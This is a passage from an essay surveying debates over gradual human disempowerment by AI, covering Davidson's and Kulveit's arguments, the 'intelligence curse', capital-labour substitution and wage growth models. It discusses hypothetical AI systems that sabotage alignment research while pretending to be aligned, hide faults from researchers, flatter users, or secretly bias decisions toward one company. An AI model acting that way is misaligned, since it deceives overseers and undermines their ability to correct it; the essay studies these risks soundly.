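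In his reply, Kulveit asked whom the AI would be aligned with. He and his co-authors assume that an institution's AI will serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. If a government's systems served the state in general, officials might approve decisions they had no real power to change. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as misalignment. An AI that serves a ministry while ignoring the minister is aligned with the ministry but not with the minister, so Kulveit can say that the danger doesn't depend on misalignment while Davidson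 says it does.

Davidson also argues that most of the work on a gradual loss of influence can wait. In his view, people would have years to study the problem and could use AI to help solve it, whereas an AI takeover or a coup may be too late to stop by the time anyone can see it coming, and powerful opponents will be working to bring it about. Christiano's stories are a reason to doubt that the work can wait, even though he and Davidson largely agree about the cause. In both stories the trouble builds slowly, but the reports that people rely on to notice it are among the first to become unreliable.

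### Whether half-aligned AI would last

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is persistently somewhat misaligned. If AI is badly misaligned, people face the more familiar danger that it will seize power. If it is very well aligned, he expects people to stay in control. He doubts AI would stay somewhat misaligned for long, because people would put millions of superhuman AI systems to work on alignment for years, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human.

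He sees two likely paths. In the first, the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress, and each generation is then better aligned and does better research than the last. In the second, the systems make little progress because they are sabotaging the work while pretending to be aligned, which is again the danger of power-seeking AI.

People might find it hard to tell which path they were on. Suppose researchers have a list of 1,000 situations in which an AI system acts against its owner's wishes, and each round of research fixes half of the faults still on the list. After ten rounds, about one is left. If each round instead taught the system to hide half of the listed faults, the list would shrink just as fast, but all 1,000 faults would remain.

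Davidson also considers AI that has no interest in alignment research but does not obstruct it. Such a system might produce work that earned a good rating but left the real problem unsolved. He thinks people would probably notice, since the system would not try to hide this, and that their attempts to correct it might produce either truly aligned AI or power-seeking AI. But he accepts that AI could remain half-aligned, and that the ideas of Kulveit and colleagues would then be most useful.

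### A world of twenty AI companies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson then built the best case he could for the other side. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, with the United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East each developing their own systems. Hundreds of smaller firms adapt these systems for particular customers. The AI has its own aims but does not seek power, and using it gives a large advantage.

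People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Some say that AI deserves to pursue its own projects, others that it is right for AI to succeed humanity, and many stop caring about anything more than 20 years away. They prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so companies sell less and less of the truthful kind. Cautious people have to use misaligned AI too, or lose what they own. Eventually, a person can compete only by using systems that deliver very little value and divert more than 99% of the resources to their own aims.

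The leaders don't stop this because there are now hundreds of them, many with ideologies that deny anything is wrong. They don't expect to die, so they have little selfish reason to act. Countries also can't verify each other's promises. One country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code, but the other country won't allow this because it fears the AI would pass on its secrets.

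Davidson found this scenario coherent but unlikely. Cultures often change radically because older generations die, and he did not expect that to happen here. He also expected fewer people to hold power, which would make agreement easier. Extinction seemed even less plausible to him, since people would see it coming and try hard to prevent it.

He then tried to construct a plausible version of the story in which alignment is solved. In this version, companies know how to build truthful AI but don't offer it, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery, so nobody hears the warning. He found this more convincing than he had expected. But he thought AI would still have to be truthful wherever people could check its answers, that this truthfulness might well carry over to other questions, and that the companies' own employees would want truthful systems.

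Krueger, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, replied that requiring misalignment was "an extremely weak condition", because he considered current AI systems misaligned already. He thought the race between AI developers showed that the process had begun. This is a good answer to anyone who treats alignment as solved, but a weaker one to Davidson's argument about half-aligned AI. That argument allows for flaws in today's systems and concerns whether those flaws would remain after years of research by much more capable AI. Davidson thought Krueger's argument was better described as competitive pressure to hand over to misaligned AI.

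Krueger also suggested that leaders could knowingly give up control. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI would take over. The AI could follow the ruler's instructions exactly for the whole century. Others would then feel pressure to accept similar deals to keep up. A possible reply in Davidson's notes is that people who expected very long and comfortable lives would become more careful about risking them.

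## The view that power passes to the few who own AI

Even if Davidson's few dozen leaders kept their power, billions of other people would have no comparable power to protect. Several researchers expect competition to disempower most people and leave a few owners and officials in charge. They think this could happen even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give the most detailed version of this view in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They ask the reader to imagine running a large company in 2030, when a new AI system does any task 20% faster and 10% better than the junior staff. The system does one employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs.

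They expect "pyramid replacement", named after the shape of a company's organisation chart. The company first hires fewer beginners, then none, and then cuts hiring at the level above. It doesn't have to dismiss anyone at first, because junior staff leave or are promoted. If it starts with 100 juniors, and a fifth of those remaining move on each year without being replaced, about half are gone after three years. Layoffs come later, perhaps in a recession that managers can use as an excuse, and as AI improves, managers lose their jobs too. Eventually only the top executives remain, and a few boards replace them with AI as well.

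Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative. They think taste, local knowledge and long-range planning might keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years. They also think regulators, unions and sceptical investors could slow the earlier stages. The sequence describes large office-based firms. A small building company, by contrast, has no layer of analysts to remove, and Drago and Laine expect capable robots to arrive later than capable office software.

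The intelligence curse is about how firms and governments act once they no longer earn their money from people. According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after people because people bring in profits or taxes, and because people can threaten an organisation's hold on power, for instance by voting. A government that lives on income tax gains from good schools and fair courts because they raise what its citizens earn. A software company does its engineers' laundry so that they won't leave for a competitor. If the money came from AI instead, spending on schools, courts or laundry would no longer pay for itself. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly.

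Drago and Laine question whether customers' preference for humans will protect jobs such as teaching, as people often argue it will. They accept that parents would still want human teachers, but they doubt that a government would go on funding schools for children who will never pay tax, and parents without wages could not pay the fees themselves.

AI directly removes the first reason for looking after people, but it removes the second only indirectly. Voters could still throw out a government that closed the schools, even if they paid little or no tax. Drago and Laine reply that a country which taxes its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind countries that don't.

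Drago and Laine also suggest checking for the curse by measuring how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies. They would take it as a sign of the curse if governments came to depend on these companies about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil, which provides about 30% and 75% of their revenue. In 2022, all corporate taxes together made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway looks after its citizens very well, however, so such a shift would show that what governments gain from their citizens had changed, but not yet that governments were neglecting them.

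Drago and Laine expect all this unless people deliberately build technology and institutions that prevent it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar concentration of the world economy and collapse of democratic institutions, but treats this outcome as a tail risk, one that is unlikely but very bad.

### Why money would buy more power

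Laine had made part of the argument in an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most valuable work better than people. Laine expects money to matter more after AGI, though many people expect it to matter less because the world will be so rich.

Rich people currently find it surprisingly hard to turn money into results. They have to hire talent, which is rare and hard for an outsider to judge, and the most talented people often care more about their subject than their salary. An investor who wants a brilliant mathematician to check dull software probably won't get one. With AI, the investor could buy as many copies of an equally able system as the budget allowed, and all of them would do the work.

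The same change would close most of the routes by which people without money have gained influence. Investment funds could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for human founders. AI could outdo human scientists, and machine-made ideologies could drown out any human thinker. Laine expects politics to change least, since most people probably want human politicians. Losing these routes matters because people who start outside power most want to change things, while those already in power usually benefit from keeping things as they are.

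Laine doubts that governments would equalize starting positions. *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality he relies on, attributes every large reduction in the past to total war, revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. In the best outcome he foresees, the world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change their place in society, and somebody might be powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. In a worse outcome, a permanent aristocracy holds unchecked power. In the worst, humanity dies out because money and power keep flowing towards AI and away from human needs.

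In a note he added to the essay, Laine explained that he was at least as concerned about humanity's collective position as about inequality between rich and poor, which some readers took to be his main worry. He also explained that by capital he meant factories and data centres as well as money.

### When capital can replace labour

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, makes the forecast of extreme inequality depend on capital and labour becoming gross substitutes, which means that capital's share of total income rises as owners accumulate more of it. If the two are gross complements, capital's share falls. Hammers and hands are complements, because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the number of hammers grows, each one earns less and the hands earn more. Robots that could do everything hands do would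 stay useful as their number grew.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

capital income / labour income = b × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and b is a constant. Suppose that K and L both start at 1 and that capital earns a third of all income, which makes b equal to 0.5. If capital per worker then grows a hundredfold, capital's share rises to about 83% when σ is 2, but falls to about 0.5% when σ is 0.5. The whole forecast depends on which side of 1 the elasticity lies.

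The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour seems to have been below 1 so far. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital had long been a good substitute for labour, so inequality would tend to grow without limit. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. But they expect advanced AI and robots to make him right about the future. For that to happen, machine-made alternatives must be good enough that customers don't shift their spending to the human versions as the machine versions become plentiful. Some jobs could remain, and wages might even be high. If some important work still needed people, the labour share could rise instead.

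If the condition held, income would become about as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel estimate that in the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They put it well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, since the richest 1% of American households own 54% of these shares and the poorer half own 1%. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house would gain little value from automation.

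Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to widen. They think the rich will go on saving more and earning higher returns, partly because the fastest-growing companies are often private and closed to small investors. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander restated Laine's argument in a milder form, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice, earns the same return and keeps the same share of the world's wealth. If a family with $100 million and a family with $1 million both reinvest everything at 10%, the richer family stays 100 times as wealthy. If the richer family earns 12% while the other still earns 10%, it is about 246 times as wealthy after fifty years. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to bring in modern equipment for workers who had too little of it.

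Trammell and Patel propose a high tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They think this would be easier in one respect than today, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. But owners could move their capital abroad much faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and all new investment goes to the other country, it takes around a decade before that country has twice as much. If capital earns 100%, it takes less than a year. The tax would therefore need international agreement, and a tax haven might grow too powerful for other countries to punish.

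The tax also needs a government that is still accountable to its people. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of labour's value, because people can have power through their ability to destroy things as well as through being needed to produce them. They hope that societies can find a tamer form of this power that gives people a say in the laws. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments that biological weapons, one of their examples of destructive power, mostly endanger people and would threaten a state less as it came to run on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people. The reply shows that basing democracy on the capacity for violence would be risky, but it doesn't affect the case for building strong protections while workers still have bargaining power.

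### Concentration without a coup

In most of these accounts, power becomes concentrated without anyone having to seize it, as firms buy cheaper labour, investors buy shares in those firms, and governments court the companies that pay the most tax. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that this could happen as owners and officials let markets and culture take their course. He is more worried about coups in which AI replaces the soldiers and officials a plotter would otherwise have to persuade, because he thinks coups would leave even fewer people in power.

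In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who researches AI and power concentration, describes a possible future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. A handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes, and people go along with this because they are getting richer. They would have to object while their living standards were rising, without the moment a coup gives people to refuse orders or go on strike.

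Hadshar's longer scenario, in *Extreme power concentration*, is less purely economic. A fictional company, Apex AI, automates its own research in 2029 and gains three of the nine seats on a council that runs all American AI development. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's computing power for AI, but the attempt fails after the council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to collapse and a Chinese lead. By 2035, the executives could take over openly but have no need to.

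However, the council's systems all run on Apex technology and secretly favour Apex. The company's market position makes this possible, but the outcome also depends largely on deception. Auditing the council's models might have exposed the bias, but audits would not stop shareholders from preferring a cheaper workforce. Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile* that people who worry about concentration disagree on whether deliberate seizure or economic forces are the greater danger, and she thinks the two could reinforce each other.

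### What competition between states rewards

An owner or minister who wanted to share the gains would still have rivals abroad. "Anarchy as Architect", a 2024 article by Morgan MacInnes and co-authors in International Studies Quarterly, argues that competition between states rewards whatever is effective, whether or not it is good for people. Anarchy here means the absence of a world government. Suppose one country spends its spare money on schools and its rival spends as much on data centres. The first country pulls ahead as long as educated workers make a country strong. If AI came to do their work, its rival would pull ahead, even if the rival's citizens were worse off.

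The same claim can explain why life improved for so many people in the past. Drago and Laine give three reasons why states have come to care more about their people over the past few centuries: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, growing wealth, and the advantage that free and educated citizens gave a state over its rivals. AI threatens that advantage. It should increase wealth, and its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict. A government could therefore go on supporting its people out of conviction, as long as the cost did not leave it vulnerable to a rival.

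Some historical evidence supports the idea that rivalry makes states change faster. *Technological Change and the International System* examined two hundred years of technology adoption and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread across more states. This finding doesn't show whether citizens gained or lost. It also suggests a trade-off. In a world dominated by one or two AI powers, there might be less pressure to neglect citizens, but only because so much power was already concentrated.

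### When rule by a few would be an existential catastrophe

The argument that rule by AI's owners could be an existential catastrophe depends on that rule being permanent, because oligarchies have existed for most of history and humanity has survived them. Trammell and Patel point out that wars and spendthrift heirs have broken up large fortunes. But an AI-run army could put down revolts without popular support, and owners might tie up their wealth in trusts that their heirs could never spend, or might never die themselves. Hadshar expects people who gained power through AI to use it to entrench themselves.

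If they succeeded, the value of the future would depend on what a few people wanted. Even if they spent a tiny part of their income keeping everyone else fed and entertained, they might use the rest of the world's resources for things of little worth. By Carlsmith's measure of lost potential, that could be an existential catastrophe.

A rich oligarchy that people could still undo would not meet this standard. If voters imposed a capital tax after fifty years of it, they would have suffered a long injustice, but most of humanity's future would still be open. Even a permanent ruling class might not meet the standard, which depends on what humanity can still achieve, because its members could still choose a much better use of their wealth. The worse case is one in which nobody can choose any more, perhaps because the founders have bound their heirs and their AI systems to a fixed plan. The fee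 tail, a legal device that kept land within a family for generations in English-speaking countries, offers a modest precedent for undoing such plans. Trammell and Patel note that most of the Western world abolished it one to two centuries ago.

The owners might also lose out to one another. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to pass eventually to those who start out richest, save the most and balance growth against the risk of going bust. Owners who spend freely on themselves or others would gradually fall behind. At the extreme, this favours a trust that spends almost nothing and lets AI manage its investments for ever. No living person might control the money, even if the trust followed its founder's instructions exactly. Parliaments could prevent this by requiring trusts to spend more, if they still had the power to do so.

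One commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects the owners to lose much sooner, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital that AI systems would understand better than human investors. The human share of capital would then fall to roughly zero. Davidson doesn't see why competition would push people to let AI own capital, because an owner can compete just as well by letting AI manage the money without supervision. He grants that aligned AI could still leave every human disempowered, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

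## The view that human work keeps its value

Accounts in which power passes to AI's owners assume that most people's work will stop being worth paying for. If firms still needed people, the second step of the argument would fail, and workers could still withhold labour that firms need. Barnett (2025) says in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that most economists lean towards this optimism about automation because average wages have risen through two centuries of it.

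Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* quotes two bold forecasts from the other side. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects AI to automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and marketers within 12 to 18 months. Suleyman's forecast about tasks could come true without Amodei's forecast about jobs, because a job can survive the loss of most of its tasks if the remaining ones become more valuable.

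### New tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe the history of automation as a race. Machines take tasks away from people, while new products and methods create tasks that people at first do better than machines. For example, spreadsheets took over adding up columns, and made it worthwhile to pay someone to work out what a 2% price rise would do to profits. David Autor and several co-authors estimated in 2024 that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs of a kind that did not exist in 1940.

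The same economists have found that new work has stopped keeping pace with automation. In 2019 Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks made up for nearly all of the displacement in the United States in the four decades after the Second World War, but for only about half of it in the three decades after 1987. Autor and his co-authors found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since about 1980, while technologies that create new work have not raised demand any more than they did before.

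Automation seems to rarely eliminate whole occupations. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that it has eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, the elevator operator. Telegraph operators also disappeared, but because people stopped sending telegrams. However, a count of occupations doesn't show how many people still work in each. Farming, for example, survived even though machines eliminated most of its jobs.

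Barnett objects to the historical argument on the grounds that earlier machines each did a few tasks, whereas AGI, as he defines it, could replace people in every task, including those not yet invented. New tasks help workers only while people do them better than machines. If an accountant needs two years to retrain for a new kind of work and a company needs two weeks to adapt its AI to it, the AI may already be doing the work by the time the accountant is ready.

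### The steps that AI can't do

Most jobs combine tasks that are of little use without one another. A contract is worthless if the lawyer has misunderstood what the client wants. When AI makes one task nearly free, the others limit how much anyone can produce, and the people who do them may be able to charge more.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare knowledge work to a sandwich. People first decide what to make, then make it, then deliver the result and take responsibility for it. In software, AI has taken over much of the middle layer, which is writing the code. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan guessed that this layer was originally only about a third of the work. If a new feature takes three days, one of them spent coding, AI that coded instantly would cut that to two. The team would produce 50% more, which is the most it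 could gain from better AI coding. In studies of how developers spend their time, coding takes between 9% and 61% of it, so the largest possible gain in output ranges from about 10% to about 156%.

Data on 100,000 developers who use the code-sharing site GitHub are consistent with this view. AI agents increased the number of lines of code these developers wrote eightfold, but releases rose by only 30%. Part of the gap may exist because AI writes more lines than a person would for the same feature. Still, firms sell software rather than lines of code, and a 30% rise in releases threatens programmers much less than an eightfold rise would.

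The obvious objection is that AI will learn to decide and deliver as well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms will delegate more decisions to AI. But they argue that once every firm can buy the same decision from a machine, that decision no longer gives any of them an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. They think this can continue without limit because software keeps getting more complex. Their argument therefore shares an assumption with the hopeful growth models, that there will always be harder work that people can do and machines can't.

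### Customers who want a person

Some work might stay with people even if a machine could do it, because the customer is paying for a person. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, this "relational sector" is the first candidate for what will stay scarce. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give sport as an example. A robot could run faster than any athlete, but people watch athletes partly because the athletes have to struggle. The three economists add that people spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. This could help human workers if people prefer humans in those fields.

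Suppose that people spent 15% of their income on services they wanted a person to provide, and all of it went to the workers. The labour share could then never fall below 15%, however good AI became. If the economy had also grown tenfold, and the labour share was 60% before, the average worker would earn two and a half times as much as now. But the 15% would depend on who had the income. A few thousand very rich households might want excellent tutors and musicians without spending close to 15% of their income on them.

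Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the preference for people is as strong as it seems. He imagines an AI system that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist, or keep a sick child away from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is stronger for therapy and medicine, which people use to get well, than for a football match, where the human players are part of the appeal. Many professions are like therapy and medicine in this respect, since people almost always hire an accountant, for example, to get their accounts done.

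### Slow institutions and accountable people

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider argument in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will arrive through the same slow process as those of earlier technologies. They still consider AI important, and compare it to the industrial revolution. In the process they describe, researchers first improve the models, then companies turn the models into products, then some people start using them, and finally whole organisations and laws adapt. In 2026 they restated the argument as a series of "speed limits" that slow the path from AI's capabilities to its economic effects.

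Proponents of this view cite electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left the rest of the building as it was, and they gained little. The large gains came after they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line, which took about 40 years. Narayanan expects a similar reorganisation around AI to take a couple of decades, and says it has hardly begun even in software.

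One reason for the delay is that AI is less reliable than its test results suggest. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a firm can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. Or it might fail at random 30% of the time on every task, which makes it useless for work that nobody checks. The usual tests don't distinguish between these cases. Narayanan's team measured models from three leading companies over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

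Laws and professional norms can also require a person to take responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to strengthen such rules, so that a future engineer resembles a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. They reject the objection that paying people to supervise AI would be too expensive. They think stories about unsupervised agents deleting a company's data attract attention because such carelessness is unusual. But they also say that nobody has good data on whether poorly supervised use is increasing, so their view is partly a hope.

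People who hold this view often cite radiology. About ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their number has grown. Narayanan thinks one reason is that cheaper and faster scans led to more scans. West (2025) replies in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* that the law forbids patients to replace a human radiologist with AI. This weakens the example as evidence that AI can't do the work. The example better supports the claim that a legal rule can keep professionals in their jobs, but no such rule protects most office workers.

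Past slowness may also be a poor guide to AI. Narayanan limits his framework to a world without a sudden break, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but expects such AI to improve mostly at tasks whose answers a computer can check. He also thinks no laboratory breakthrough could put everybody out of work, because the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory.

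He also responds to stories like Critch's Production Web. He says a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were aligned, so societies should refuse to allow it. Critch would presumably reply that countries that refuse will lose business to countries that don't. Slow adoption gives governments time to agree on rules, but they may still fail to agree.

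### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some people argue that humans would have work even if AI did everything better. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties both gain from trade when each concentrates on whatever costs it least in other goods. Suppose that AI and a person can each write contracts or do research at these rates:

| | Contracts per hour | Units of research per hour |
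|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better at both research and writing contracts. But the AI could do ten units of research in the time it takes to write a contract, while the person could do only one in the time they take to write one. So the person should write the contracts. If a firm needs ten contracts and has ten hours of AI time, the AI can write them in one hour and produce 900 units of research in the other nine. If a person spends ten hours writing them instead, the AI can do research the whole time and produce 1,000 units.

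The person has added 100 units of research, and the firm gains as long as the person's wage is low enough. The highest wage it will pay depends on the price of AI. The person writes one contract an hour, which saves a tenth of an hour of AI time. If an hour of AI costs $20, the firm will pay the person at most $2 an hour, because above that it would be cheaper to have the AI write the contract. Comparative advantage ensures that there is some wage at which the firm gains from hiring the person, but that wage may not be enough to live on. As Barnett puts it, the principle is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food.

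Restrepo explains why specialising doesn't protect the worker. In the textbook example of two countries trading two goods, a large enough country makes both, and its costs set the prices. People often conclude instead that each country will make only one. Likewise, with enough computers, AI would write most of the contracts as well as doing the research, and a person could charge no more for a contract than an AI-written one costs.

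Wages could still be high if AI stayed scarce and expensive. For the person in the example to earn $30 an hour, an hour of AI would have to cost $300. That could happen if there were far too few chips for all the valuable research firms wanted AI to do. But according to autumn 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance in tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. One more year at that rate would cut the price of an hour of AI from $20 to about $1.54, and the person's highest possible hourly wage to 15 cents.

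The supply of chips is more encouraging for workers, because it could keep AI labour scarce for some years if an agent does no more in an hour than a person. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million leading AI agents at once. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people with a 40-hour week, while the world has more than three billion workers. But the same chips could run billions of agents based on efficient open models, which might be good enough for many office tasks.

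### Wages while people still have an edge

Growth models turn these arguments into forecasts, and their results differ mainly because of their assumptions about what AI can't do. The more hopeful models leave some work for people. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) starts with the fall in the American labour share from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It assumes competitive markets and an economy in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Under these assumptions, the labour share that maximises the average wage depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, more automation will lower the share and raise the average wage.

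Automation can raise wages even when it reduces workers' share of output, because total output is much larger. If a worker produces $100,000 and receives 60%, the wage is $60,000. If automation raises output to $125,000 and lowers the worker's share to 55%, the wage is $68,750. The paper estimates that further automation would still raise wages, though it warns that inequality might rise and wages in some sectors might fall.

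*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result and shows when it would stop holding. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, which is narrower than the elasticity between labour and capital in general. AI lowers labour's share of income whenever the elasticity between labour and AI is above 1. At the moderate value treated as realistic in the model, wages still rise because AI continues to complement workers. If AI becomes a perfect substitute, wages fall even though output per worker keeps growing.

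An average can also obscure losses among the professionals whom competition displaces first. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI makes GDP 32% higher by 2030. In that case, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations grows faster, and workers move from cognitive occupations into the others. This would be painful for lawyers and analysts, but people would still be needed in large numbers.

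### Wages when AI can do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the point at which human workers lose their edge over AI. They divide all work into small tasks, which are automated in order from the simplest to the most complex. Automation pushes wages down by leaving workers fewer tasks, while the accumulation of capital pushes wages up by making workers more productive in the tasks that remain. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, but they collapse if AI can do every task that people can.

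In the current version of the paper, Korinek and Suh add that wages can fall before AI reaches that limit, if automation proceeds faster than capital accumulates and leaves too many people competing for the remaining tasks. The graph in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, in which wages rise and then collapse, was inspired by a scenario with such a limit. Nottingham points out that this scenario is only one of several Korinek and Suh worked out.

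Restrepo gives AI no limit at all. He assumes that it can do any work for some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows forever. In his terms, bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, as the production of food and energy does, while supplementary work such as crafts or hospitality doesn't. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and some supplementary work may stay entirely with people because it isn't worth the computing. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

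Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the supply of computing, H is the computing it would take to do everything that people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Workers earn exactly what it would cost a computer to replace them. The labour share is H/(Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows. Supplementary work doesn't change this, because a person who charged more than the cost of a computer would lose the work to one.

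How long this takes is very uncertain. Restrepo equates one person's work with between 10^15 and 10^18 computer operations a second, and cites an estimate of 10^21 for all the world's computers. With eight billion people, computing would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold before the labour share fell to a half, which would take between 13 and 23 years if it doubled every year. The per-person figure relies on a comparison with brains, which is a crude guide to what a machine needs to do somebody's job, so even this range may be too narrow.

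In Restrepo's model, the effect on workers also depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually, total wages grow and people have time to move to other work. If knowledge of how to automate tasks is scarce, each discovery can remove a whole group's work at once. People who do the last task in their field that AI can't do may earn a large premium until someone discovers how to automate it. The bottleneck argument therefore holds only temporarily in this model.

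Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be higher than in a world without AGI. His proof is that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so competitive firms would have to pay them at least that much. The proof fails if people also need land or energy, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for those resources. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of both.

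Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with no AI automation, whereas today's workers would start from partial automation. They also point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job, and that very rich owners might use political power to pay workers less than they produce. But they expect the transition to be slow. One study of tasks that computer vision can already do found that human labour would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The prices Epoch AI reports are falling much faster, but they are for solving test problems, which may be a small part of the cost of automating a workplace.

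Scarce land is central to Barnett's forecast. He starts from a standard production function,

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where A is technology, L is labour, K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. The wage equals what one more worker adds to output. AGI works like a huge increase in L. Take exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for illustration. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, they fall by only 37%, and technology that was 58% more productive would cancel the loss.

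Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages rising for many years. But he expects technological progress to slow eventually, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Limited land would then push wages down, as it did in farming societies before the industrial revolution. In those societies, wages could not stay below the cost of the food a worker needed, because people starved and labour became scarce. With AGI, wages could fall as low as the cost of running a machine.

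He puts the chance that wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are his guesses rather than results from the model. He doesn't predict starvation, since people can have income other than wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as their wages collapse.

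Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, the hosts of the podcast Justified Posteriors, discussed Restrepo's paper, which barely changed their views. Benzell expected a large decline in the labour share but thought it implausible that the share would get close to zero in any period worth planning for. He raised his estimate of the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI from 70% to 71%. Fradkin doubted that a result about the infinite future is much use for predicting the next hundred years. His doubt about timing is reasonable, but most of the labour share could be gone long before it reached zero.

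High wages would not be enough to preserve workers' bargaining power. In an ordinary production function where labour has an exponent of 0.6, output falls by about a third if half of all workers strike. In Restrepo's model, once labour earns 1% of income, the same strike reduces output by half a percent. The strikers "would not be missed", in his phrase, even if they were better paid than anyone is today.

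## Whether professionals who use AI can compete with AI working alone

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. A year later Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. In 2005 a chess website held a tournament open to people, computers and any combination of them. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also had computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov attributed their win to the way they worked with their machines. He also wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, had been no match for a strong player with a laptop.

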